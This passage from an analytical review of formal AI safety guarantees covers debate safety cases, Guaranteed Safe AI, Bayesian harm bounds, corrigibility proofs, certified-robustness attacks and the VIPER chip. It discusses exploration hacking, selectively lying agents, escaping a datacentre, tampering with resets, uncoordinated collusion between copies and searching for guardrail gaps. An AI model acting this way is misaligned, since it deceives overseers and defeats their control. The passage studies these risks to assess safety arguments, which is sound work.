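The soundness half also depends on an estimator that nobody knows how to build. The proof constructs it by a form of gradient descent. Each step compares the estimator's probabilities with the truth, which would take exponential time to find, so no developer could run the procedure. The proof requires only that the estimator exists and is reasonably small. UK AISI suspects that the exponential time is unavoidable and asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample.

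"Reasonably small" here refers to how the estimator's size grows with the length of the question. The size bound also has a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. Suppose ε is 0.1, so that the theorem guarantees only 60% correct answers, and the length of the full argument is the square of the question's length. With the theorem's unstated constants set to 1, the prover splits each claim into about 12,800 subclaims, and the factor has about 7,700 digits. To guarantee an error rate of 0.1%, the prover would have to list about two billion subclaims per round. These are upper limits from a proof, and a much smaller estimator might do well in practice, but the developer would then be relying on that practical performance and could not cite the theorem for it. UK AISI lists reducing these factors as another open problem.

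### The four claims in the safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide their argument into four main claims. All the evidence is hypothetical, since the sketch describes what a future developer would have to show. This table separates what a proof could contribute from the rest:

| Claim | What the theorem covers | What needs tests or expert judgement | What has no evidence yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | Good strategies of bounded size exist | Rewards have levelled off and outputs look reasonable; training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Exploration hacking is the main danger (blank box); exploration guarantees |
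| 2. At equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | Debate gives the same answers as a much longer process, if the assumptions hold | The longer process finds the truth; judges have no large systematic errors | Stability (blank box) |
| 3. The error rate stays below ε in use | Nothing | The developer has set up continuous retraining correctly | No blank box |
| 4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Nothing | Threat modelling; a calculation of how many bad actions the agent could take | No blank box |

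The theorem gives the second claim the most support, but not enough to establish it. Debate is supposed to reproduce the result of an imaginary process that examines every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each one. Nobody could run this process in practice, so the developer has to argue that it would find the truth. Buhl and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Some truths, such as which research idea is promising, may be known only from long experience, and a debater may be unable to argue for them step by step. A debater could also use the same word in two senses. In the pharmacy example, one subclaim might establish that a drug is "safe" for adults and another might rely on its being "safe" for children. Some older forms of debate penalize this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

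Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, but shared biases will not. A developer could run trial debates in mathematics, where it can check the answers, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions whose answers it can't check. The sketch also replaces most human judges with AI systems that imitate them, which might deliberately misrepresent human judgement. In experiments so far, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but it has not reliably helped when judges and debaters had the same information.

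### Has training found the equilibrium?

The first claim has the largest gaps. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training can find the equilibrium. They point out that computers can quickly solve similar games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate in ordinary language is far too large for that.

A model might also avoid some strategies on purpose, which is called exploration hacking. Suppose a debater could make a strong counterargument but never does, to keep humans from learning about it. Training then never rewards the counterargument, so the model does not learn to use it, and rewards level off as they would at a true equilibrium. To rule this out, the developer needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that a model in training has not avoided strategies that would earn high rewards. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to get a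 robust one, and call this a major gap. They leave the evidence box blank for the claim that exploration hacking is the main danger at this point, which they admit is mostly a hunch.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward did not fall, that would be some evidence that the prover had not been holding back, but the reward would also stay the same if the estimator was avoiding certain strategies. Another idea is to take many samples from a weaker, trusted model and use the best of them to estimate how much the stronger model should have discovered. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new methods for examining a model's internals. They are optimistic partly because the problem is well defined. A developer would only have to decide whether the model had passed up reward, not what counts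 as scheming.

In the first published experiment that trained language models on this protocol, the debaters did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, started both debaters from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, and had them debate questions about long reading passages, with larger commercial models judging the final claims. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without training ever reaching that equilibrium.

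The result is evidence against assuming the first claim, but weak evidence about what larger models would do. Training lasted at most 100 rounds, and the prover was updated only every fifth round, so it had at most 20 updates. Guan and Hou also departed from the protocol by training the estimator directly on the judges' answers instead of through the game's rewards. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, because they could match it to assumptions that did not hold in their setting. A test with much larger models would be more convincing.

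Guan and Hou also change the theorem slightly in retelling it. They say that a prover making false claims has a negative expected reward if the estimator is well calibrated, but soundness is a weaker condition that allows a prover that is always wrong to earn up to η. They also equate stability with independent supporting evidence, which is only one way to achieve stability.

### How many errors remain?

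For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent while it works. For the fourth, they need a setting where no small number of errors can do much harm. They suggest that a developer could express the combined result as a regret bound, which limits how much worse the agent does than a perfectly aligned one:

total regret = O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. (This ρ has nothing to do with the stability condition.)

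The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations. It grows with the square root of T, so the loss per decision shrinks over time. The second term is the loss from errors that debate cannot remove, which stays the same for each decision. If ε′ is 0.001 and the agent makes a million decisions, a thousand errors remain however well the retraining works. If the developer retrains after every 100 decisions, the first term is even larger, at 100,000 times ρ compared with 1,000 times ρ for the second.

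The safety case therefore depends heavily on ρ. A thousand errors might be tolerable if they are small mistakes in research papers, but not if each is a chance to escape from the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every remaining error is as harmful as the setting allows, then argue that sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent can take in one run.

Suppose a run has 2,000 actions and sabotage requires ten bad ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, the developer should expect two errors per run. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in 20,000. But the error rate is an average, so an agent that behaves perfectly in four runs and takes ten bad actions in the fifth also has an error rate of 0.1%. The developer needs a separate reason to think that errors will not cluster like this. Retraining on every action and resetting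 the datacentre might provide one, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could interfere with the reset, or copies of it could coordinate without communicating.

They judge their own argument fairly. They say it is not strong with current techniques, and that developers need much better ones before relying on arguments of this kind. They also don't extend it to high-stakes settings, where a few errors could be catastrophic and the third and fourth claims both fail.

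### 101 votes that are really one

One way to make an argument stable is for the prover to back each judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and for the protocol to take a majority vote. Theorem 8.3 shows that this produces a stable argument if every judgement has enough independent evidence.

A majority vote is much more reliable when the votes are independent. Suppose there are 101 votes and each is wrong 10% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is below about 10⁻¹⁴ by Hoeffding's inequality, and the exact figure is nearer 10⁻²⁴. If they all depend on the same faulty source, they are wrong together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many votes are added from that source. A judge who checks the votes one at a time will see a 10% error rate in both cases.

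*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an online post that no specialist had checked when it appeared, applies this point to Theorem 8.3. It also includes a formula for cases between the two extremes. Suppose there are m votes, each with error variance σ², and any two have correlation c. The variance of their sum is mσ² plus m(m − 1) covariances of cσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

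σ²(1 + (m − 1)c)/m

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have this variance, which is m/(1 + (m − 1)c). For example, 101 votes are equivalent to about 50 independent votes if the correlation is 0.01, and about nine if it is 0.1. As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/c, so a correlation of 0.01 limits it to 100 even if the prover supplies a billion pieces of evidence.

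The effective number can still overstate how reliable a majority vote is. A majority can do worse than it does under the shared blind spot, which the post calls the worst case. Suppose that exactly 51 of the 101 votes, picked at random, are wrong in 19.8% of cases, and that none are wrong otherwise. Each vote is still wrong 10% of the time. The correlation is 0.44, which gives an effective number of about 2.2 votes, but the majority is wrong 19.8% of the time, about twice as often as a single vote.

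The protocol's designers acknowledge that asking the judges more questions is not enough to verify independence. UK AISI warns that an AI could make people overconfident by supplying many pieces of seemingly independent evidence that share a source, and that human biases are highly correlated between judges. Guan and Hou's experiment may have had this problem. To reflect the stability requirement, they had AI models check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. They call the checks independent, but models that misread a passage once may well misread it the same way again. The post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, but acknowledges that a patient prover could first build up a clean record.

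### Does instability threaten safety or only usefulness?

Buhl and colleagues reply that the protocol needs stability only to be useful. They say that if a question has no stable argument, the protocol returns no answer rather than a false one. The theorem partly supports them, because it assumes stability for completeness but not for soundness. Without stability, a good estimator can still deny a dishonest prover a high reward.

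However, the published protocol requires the prover to answer yes or no, with no option for "no answer". UK AISI's list is also less reassuring than the sketch. UK AISI notes there that developers will not know in advance whether debate can solve a given problem, and that where no perfect answer exists, the debate "could output anything". The protection from soundness applies to averages. If the estimator plays well, a developer who sees a low average reward knows that training has failed. But the developer cannot tell from the reward which individual answers are false, and with a poor estimator the reward may not be low at all.

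The reply is weaker still if the developer relies on majority votes for stability. The voting procedure replaces the original argument with a new one, and the two are sure to reach the same conclusion only if the evidence is independent. If it is not, the new argument can be stable but wrong. The protocol's designers acknowledge that when majority votes are used, safety does depend on knowing that the evidence is independent.

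The same distinction was at issue in a dispute over the paper's title, which described the protocol as avoiding obfuscation. Barnes praised the technical work in an online discussion but called the title "a bit misleading" and said she believed it would be changed in the next version. She did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Someone asked whether she had already thought of them as a problem only for completeness, in which case the result might still be news to most other people. She said she had. A developer can always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will lose some honest arguments by doing so. The hard part is telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and she did not think the protocol did this for her original examples.

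Her criticism of the title seems right, and it is compatible with the theorem. The more careful claim in the paper's abstract is that the protocol mitigates the problem under certain stability assumptions. The stronger wording also appears in UK AISI's list of the protocol's advantages, which includes "avoiding obfuscated arguments".

### From a low error rate to good intentions

In a discussion of high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues go further and suggest that if a theorem showed that the error rate was at most ε, one should in practice put "significant weight on something like full intent alignment". Intent alignment means that the system is trying to do what its developers want. They reason that human judges may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the remaining errors might be harmless. They add that they are far from confident in this line of work.

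The suggestion is partly right. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that an agent is aligned, a 30% chance that it is often dishonest, and a 10% chance that it is honest except on rare occasions when a lie would be valuable and hard to detect. A proved error bound would rule out the often dishonest agent if all the bound's assumptions were met. The probability of alignment would then rise from 60% to about 86%. The probability of the selective liar would also rise, from 10% to about 14%, because that agent meets the error bound too.

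The developer would have learned a lot about ordinary dishonesty but nothing about whether the agent was aligned or selectively dishonest. Selective dishonesty is also the main danger the sketch's fourth claim has to address, so Buhl and colleagues assume there that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They could not use the more hopeful assumption in a safety case without evidence. A developer could look for that evidence by planting mistakes of different severity in debates and counting how many of each kind the judges miss.

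## What do other alignment guarantees assume?

Debate is a way to train a model. Other researchers propose checking a model's outputs before they can do harm, or specifying exactly what the model should maximise. Their theorems need different assumptions from debate's, some of which are easier to test.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches, not a single theorem. A system belongs to the family if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

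- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. It may produce a full proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

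Suppose the hospital puts a small program, a gatekeeper, between its pharmacy assistant and the wards. The specification limits a certain drug to 10 milligrams per kilogram of a child's body weight. In the world model, the ward's scales are accurate to within half a kilogram. If a child's recorded weight is 8 kilograms, the gatekeeper blocks any dose above 75 milligrams, the limit for a child of 7.5 kilograms. This works without the exact weight, however the assistant arrived at the dose. But if a nurse enters the weight in pounds, the proof will still be correct and the gatekeeper will allow about 171 milligrams, more than twice the true limit.

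Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models run from level 0, with no explicit model, through learned black-box simulators at level 1 to formally verified abstractions of physics at level 4. Level 5 again has no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0, with no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want. The dose limit, a hand-written rule for a limited property, is at level 3. A rule against harmful advice would be far harder to write, because whether advice is harmful depends on what people do with it.

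The guarantee depends most on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in a footnote. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand.

### What did the argument with the critics settle?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers had verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but nobody had proved that the craft would land. Dickson also argued that formal models of the most serious AI threats would have to include human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely.

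Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied less than a year later in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that the guarantees are about a model, but argued that the model can be imprecise as long as it is not wrong. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that uses it is sound if the temperature does stay below 50. This is called sound overapproximation, and the gatekeeper's half-kilogram margin is another example. She also proposed monitors that switch to a cautious backup system when the world departs from the model.

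Ammann's reply works better for scales than for biology. Dickson had claimed that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a simulation of an entire body. Ammann answered that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, though this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. That check requires much less computation, but she acknowledged that it is still beyond current methods. It also overapproximates only one route to harm, so it would miss a dangerous sequence that somebody inserts into cells with a gene-editing tool.

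Steve Omohundro, another co-author, defended a narrower claim in the same discussion. A safety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. Proving this seems much more feasible, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe.

A critic who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted called the programme ["vaporware"]. He complained that its advocates limit it to well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but invoke the dangers of near-future AI when arguing for its importance. He also said that runtime monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This is wrong for a conditional guarantee, since the monitor is there to detect when the condition fails. But he has a point about the word "guaranteed", which does not suggest that anything needs monitoring.

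The computer scientist Tom Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is provable given certain assumptions, and measuring its progress by how far those assumptions shrink. One advocate retitled a post accordingly. Another person said he had given similar feedback when the original term was coined, and regretted that the longer phrase was not catchy. Using the longer phrase would improve a safety case, although readers would still need to know what the assumptions were.

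In the exchange, Ammann clarified that the programme does not claim to offer "100% safety" and is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She thought it better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and similar control problems. The participants did not settle whether anyone can build models of complicated systems that are both sound and precise enough to be useful. One defender pointed to projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, as future tests, but agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

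No one in the exchange cited a test on a frontier model, and the programme does not try to prove anything about such a model's internal workings. The strongest claim the programme could support today is that a gatekeeper keeps a system within stated limits in a well-understood setting, provided the gatekeeper's model of that setting is sound. A hospital could use that claim for what the assistant tells pharmacists about doses, but not for the rest of what it tells them.

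### A bound on harm from an unknown world

If people can't write the world model, a machine has to learn it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to bound the risk of an action when many theories of the world fit the data. They assume that one of the theories is right, but not that we know which. Using the most pessimistic theory's estimate would be safe, but there may always be a theory that predicts disaster, so they consider only theories that are plausible enough.

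The system starts with a prior, which gives each theory a probability before any data arrive, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories by their updated probabilities. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The main bound, Proposition 4.5, holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions:

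P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories, if α < δ × the prior probability of the true theory

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and an action's chance of causing harm under them is 0.1%, 2% and 60%, respectively. If α is 5%, only the first two theories count as plausible, and the system reports a risk of 2%. Lowering α to 0.5% makes the third plausible too, which raises the reported risk to 60%.

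The most important assumption is the prior, because it limits how large α can be. To be 95% sure of the bound, a developer who sets α at 0.5% must have given the true theory a prior probability above 10%. With α at 5%, the prior probability would have to be above 100%, which is impossible. The developer doesn't know which theory is true, so they cannot directly check whether its prior is high enough. A rich set of theories can require a much smaller α. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and the prior halves with every bit, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². Almost any theory that the data have not refuted could then be enough to block an action. If the true theory is not in the set, the bound does not apply.

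An earlier result, Proposition 3.3, doesn't require choosing α, but it assumes that the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. Once the system has seen enough data, it can then use the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, though the proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent changes what it observes by acting, so its data will rarely be independent. Proposition 4.5 drops this assumption.

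Both results need data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce such data to future work. In one example they give of how this could go wrong, two theories agree on everything except that one predicts harm and the other predicts recorded harm. No observation can distinguish the theories as long as the records are accurate. If α is small enough, both theories remain plausible, and the system can refuse an action that would tamper with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

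Their only experiment uses a toy problem. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. At the start, all 1,024 possible reward vectors are equally likely. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often caused an explosion. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

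The theorem probably did not cover the useful settings of α. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, it gives no guarantee once α exceeds 1/1,024. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, although it overestimated the risk of safer ones.

The bound also applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action has a 10% chance of causing death, an agent that takes 25 actions has a 93% chance of dying. Even if the chance of harm is one in a million per action, the chance of at least one harm over a million independent actions is 63%.

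A revision that cites work from 2025 still lists six open problems, including how to compute the probabilities, how to avoid excessive caution and how to correct for errors in a learned estimator. Estimator errors matter most for a safety case, because an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong. For now, the result could support a numerical claim about a small decision problem in which the developer can list every theory, but for a frontier model it supports only the choice of a cautious design.

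### Provably corrigible agents

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the off-switch game, a standard model of the problem, an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. Earlier work showed that an assistant has a reason to leave the off switch working if it is unsure what people want and treats their decisions as evidence. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant five separate scores instead of relying on this uncertainty. The scores are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, and he weights them so that safety always takes priority over the task.

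Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions if the task score is between −1 and 1 and any irreversible effect gets the full penalty of −1. An assistant that waits gets 7 points for deference. Even if it then lies, causes the most irreversible damage and gets the worst task result, it loses 4, 3 and 1, and ends with −1. An assistant that doesn't wait starts at −7. If it tells the truth and gets the best task result, it gains 4 and 1, and ends with −2. So an assistant that maximises the total always waits. Theorem 1 proves this in general for one round, along with similar results for truth and irreversible effects.

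The proof is sound but not surprising, since the scores reward waiting directly. It is harder to establish whether a real model would maximise these scores. Theorem 2 allows for some error. It bounds the probability of unsafe behaviour in one round by C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where ε_model is the largest error in the learned total score, ε_ctrl is how far the assistant falls short of the best possible score, and C depends on the weights. With the weights above, C is about 2.3, so if ε_ctrl and ε_model are both 0.001, the probability is at most about 1.2%.

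According to the abstract of the July 2025 version, the scores need only be accurate to a given mean-squared error. The theorem has a much stronger requirement, that the error be limited in every possible history of the game. Suppose the learned score is perfect in 39,999 of 40,000 equally likely histories and 20 points too high in the other. The mean-squared error is only 0.01. But if the assistant acts without approval in that history, the error could raise its score from −2 to 18. Waiting can never earn more than 12, so an assistant that is good at maximising its score will find that history.

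Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds, but its conditions are much harder to meet. They involve the discount factor γ, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Each safety margin must exceed the largest difference that later rounds could make, or the assistant might misbehave now for a later gain. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist only if γ is below one third at best. The limit is actually below one ninth, because the condition compares each margin with the sum of all the weights. One margin is smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight. With γ this low, the assistant would hardly plan ahead. For larger values of γ, he suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping every round to the same range can't raise the limit above one half, since it also shrinks the margins.

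The bound on failure also grows quickly. With γ below one ninth, ten rounds multiply the single-round errors by more than 400 million. The guarantee that people benefit overall requires the average task score in safe rounds to be at least the maximum possible score. That can hold only if the assistant always achieves the maximum, and the theorem then allows no error.

The proof of Theorem 3 also contains a slip. It subtracts the full effect of later rounds, then in the next step treats that effect as proportional to how often the assistant misbehaves. The proof can be repaired, because later rounds change only when the assistant's action does, but a reader who checked only the theorem's statement would miss the slip.

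Even a perfect version would be demanding to use, because the assistant must wait for approval of every action. A research agent that takes 2,000 actions in a run would need 2,000 decisions. The benefit results also assume that people refuse whenever they have reason to expect an action would be worse than shutting down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites earlier work showing that blind obedience reduces value when people make mistakes and the agent understands their preferences well.

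Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalisation. He suggests measuring deference by the probability that a language model produces a stop token, and truthfulness with existing factual tests. But generalisation is a large part of the safety problem. *The Veto Variable* also considers whether rewarding deference in training would make it stable, and finds that this depends on whether the deference carries over to unfamiliar situations.

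Nayebi's paper contains proofs but no experiments on a trained model. The nearest tests are of a rival proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which modifies an agent's goal so that it accepts updates. In a small simulated world, agents with the modified goal usually accepted shutdown, while the alternatives almost never did. Language models told to pursue the modified goal also showed much less incorrigible behaviour. This is encouraging, but a prompt is only an instruction, and another prompt might give the model a different one.

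Others are already citing Nayebi's work without its conditions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) says that his framework "provably satisfies corrigibility criteria", without mentioning learning error. Nayebi's own abstract became more specific in one respect. It originally announced the "first implementable framework for corrigibility", while the November 2025 revision claims the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

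Today the theorem could support the claim that an assistant will wait for approval in a one-round game if it maximises these scores with a known worst-case error. A developer could also cite it as a reason to keep safety scores separate from task rewards. The theorem would not be evidence that a particular language model is corrigible.

### Certificates that attackers got around

Researchers have had longer to attack certified robustness, a family of guarantees for image classifiers. A certificate guarantees that changing an image by less than a certain distance will not change the classifier's label, but not that the label is correct.

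The distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. For a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a certificate for a distance of 0.5, in the usual Euclidean measure, covers a change of 0.005 to every pixel. Brightening every pixel by 0.02 moves the image a distance of 2, four times the certified limit, but few people would see the difference.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein exploited this in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020). They made smooth changes to images, large in distance but hard to see. The classifiers mislabelled the altered images and issued strong certificates for them. These "spoofed" certificates were mathematically correct, because every nearby image got the same wrong label. They would have misled anyone who took a certificate as a sign that nobody had tampered with the image.

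*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding errors can break guarantees whose proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein searched just inside the certified distance, where the label is guaranteed not to change, for images whose label changed because of rounding. In the easier of their two settings, they succeeded on more than 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers, up to 23% against a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% against a neural network. Some of the rounding errors were as small as 10⁻¹³.

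The two attacks call for different remedies. Jin and colleagues proposed repairing a false assumption with interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error and shrinks the certificate to match. The spoofed certificates already had correct proofs, so a more careful proof would not stop them. The remedy there is to claim less, or to certify against changes that better match what people notice.

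### In defence of imperfect theorems

No frontier model is known to meet the assumptions of any of these theorems. The theorems can still be useful as evidence, since a standard that excluded them for this reason would exclude most other evidence too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A developer who relies only on tests also assumes that the AI model will behave in use as it did in the tests.

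A theorem can also replace a difficult question with an easier one. Suppose someone proved that an AI system is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is unproved, but mathematicians have good reasons to believe it, so the theorem would be excellent evidence of safety. A theorem that instead assumed the system has good intentions would be much less useful, because good intentions are nearly as hard to establish as safety itself.

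A false assumption sometimes does little harm. A proof that a machine obeys its off switch under Newtonian physics would probably still be good evidence, even though the world is quantum, because the difference doesn't affect the switch. But small inaccuracies can also matter a lot. A proof might assume that training follows a smooth path, while real training moves in steps and could jump to a different outcome where the path divides. Defenders of theorems reply that researchers should start with weak assumptions, test them, and build on the results that hold up.

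It therefore matters how quickly a conclusion weakens as its assumptions fail. Nayebi's one-round bound weakens in proportion to the error, while his bound for many rounds becomes useless almost immediately. The Bayesian bound can still hold when the true theory has a low prior, if α is made smaller, but not when the prior is zero. It also matters whether anyone is looking for the failures. A rounding error of 10⁻¹³ would almost never affect an ordinary photograph, but Jin and colleagues found images where it did. A capable AI system trying to get past a guardrail could search in the same way.

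The hospital's gatekeeper does well by both standards. If the scales are wrong by a little more than half a kilogram, the largest dose it allows is only slightly too high. The nurses aren't trying to deceive it. The hospital can also see from the proof that it needs to check the scales, the units and the dose limit, which a pharmacist could do in an afternoon.

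## What happened when other fields relied on theorems?

Nobody has yet relied on an alignment theorem long enough to see how reliable the assurance is. Chip designers, cryptographers and software companies have offered theorems as reasons for trust since at least the 1980s, and in several cases outsiders later checked what the theorems covered.

### VIPER, a chip advertised as proved correct

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence research station, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a fault could kill people. Kershaw, who led the project, wrote in *The VIPER Microprocessor* (1987) that computers could in principle prevent many accidents in aircraft and nuclear reactors, but were not yet reliable enough to take charge of human lives. VIPER was deliberately simple. It had no interrupts in the usual sense, and it stopped if it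 detected an error. Its designers intended from the start to have it formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet its specification.

They described the chip at four levels. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the chip's registers and memory, and the major-state level breaks each instruction into steps. The block level describes the main units, such as the one that does arithmetic, and the gate level is the circuit itself. A complete verification would prove that the circuit does what the top level says. This table shows how far the work got:

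| Levels compared | Work done |
|---|---|
| Top and major state | One of the designers produced a proof by hand, which later turned out to be wrong; Avra Cohn completed a machine-checked proof |
| Top and block | Cohn began a machine-checked proof but did not finish it |
| Block and gate | RSRE ran simulations with more than 6,000 input patterns, without proving that they covered every case |

RSRE had hired the University of Cambridge, where Cohn worked, to do the machine-checked proofs. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reported the finished proof. The proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences, and it exposed errors in the major-state model. For example, the model checked the previous contents of the instruction register for illegal instructions, instead of checking the instruction it had just fetched. The designers also learned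 from the machine-checked proof that their hand proof was wrong. The errors did not appear in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents.

The finished proof gave little evidence that the VIPER chip worked. As Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, both levels of description used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never had to establish what the unit did, and a chip whose arithmetic was entirely wrong could have passed.

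The block level did describe the arithmetic. Cohn (1988), in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, derived what the block model does for every type of instruction, but she didn't prove that the results match the top level. Some of the missing steps look trivial. For addition, the top level keeps the last 32 bits of a 34-bit sum, and the block level keeps the last 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. A person can see that these agree, but a machine-checked proof needed a theory of bit strings that nobody had developed. The agreement was much less obvious for other operations.

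Part of the block model was a diagram, which Cohn had to translate into logic with some guesswork. In her first attempt she swapped two line names and derived plausible results from the mistaken version. She later found the error through an unsystematic inspection. The theorem prover could not detect it because it could check only what followed from her description.

RSRE's advertising left all this out. Charter Technologies, which held the licence to sell the technology, published a leaflet offering a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another company advertised that the gate-level design had been proved. Two of VIPER's designers had already made the same claim in a 1987 technical paper. Cohn wrote that this claim could be called false, and warned that people who took such statements as a promise that the design could not fail might cause a catastrophe. She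 wanted anyone who called a chip "verified" to state the level of the models, the assumptions and the features the proof did not cover. VIPER's proof did not cover safety features such as resetting the chip and stopping when the memory failed to respond.

VIPER's first commercial customer outside defence was Teknis, an Australian company building a control system for railway signals and crossings. By July 1990 it had been working with VIPER for 18 months and was threatening to sue for misrepresentation, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) forwarded to other researchers in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Cohn had delivered her critical report to RSRE in May 1988, but Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989. Marconi, which was making the chips, said nobody had shown it the report.

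NASA commissioned an independent review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". The reviewers found that the proof was unfinished and that RSRE had simulated the 32-bit arithmetic unit only as eight separate four-bit slices. The specification also never established that the chip's "addition" operation corresponds to the addition of signed whole numbers. The reviewers weren't entirely neutral, because Hunt had designed and verified his own chip, and the report uses its successor as the standard of comparison. But Kershaw, who was on VIPER's side, acknowledged in the report's foreword that the proof was incomplete. He remained confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips.

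Charter, not Teknis, sued the Ministry of Defence over the ministry's claims for VIPER, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). In 1987, MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted that a court would one day have to decide what counts as a proof. In *A sociologist amongst the theorem provers* (2004), he called the case the first litigation about the nature of mathematical proof. However, Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on the question.

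The ministry's defence depended partly on what "proof" means. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes formal proof, the standard logicians use, from rigorous argument, the standard mathematicians use. VIPER had a good deal of rigorous argument behind it, but a customer would have been unwise to accept this as equivalent to formal proof, since the hand proof was also a rigorous argument and it was wrong.

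No one is known to have been hurt, and the chip may well have been excellent. In Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, a defence minister says that nobody had found an error in the design and that VIPER remained the best processor available for safety-critical work. He could have been right even though the advertisements were wrong. He also said that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control was using VIPER at the time. Three years earlier, in Hansard (1988), the ministry expected to use the chip in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s.

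### OAEP, a proof with a gap

VIPER's proofs were mostly unfinished. Cryptographers had a finished proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption, and relied on it for seven years before one of them found a gap.

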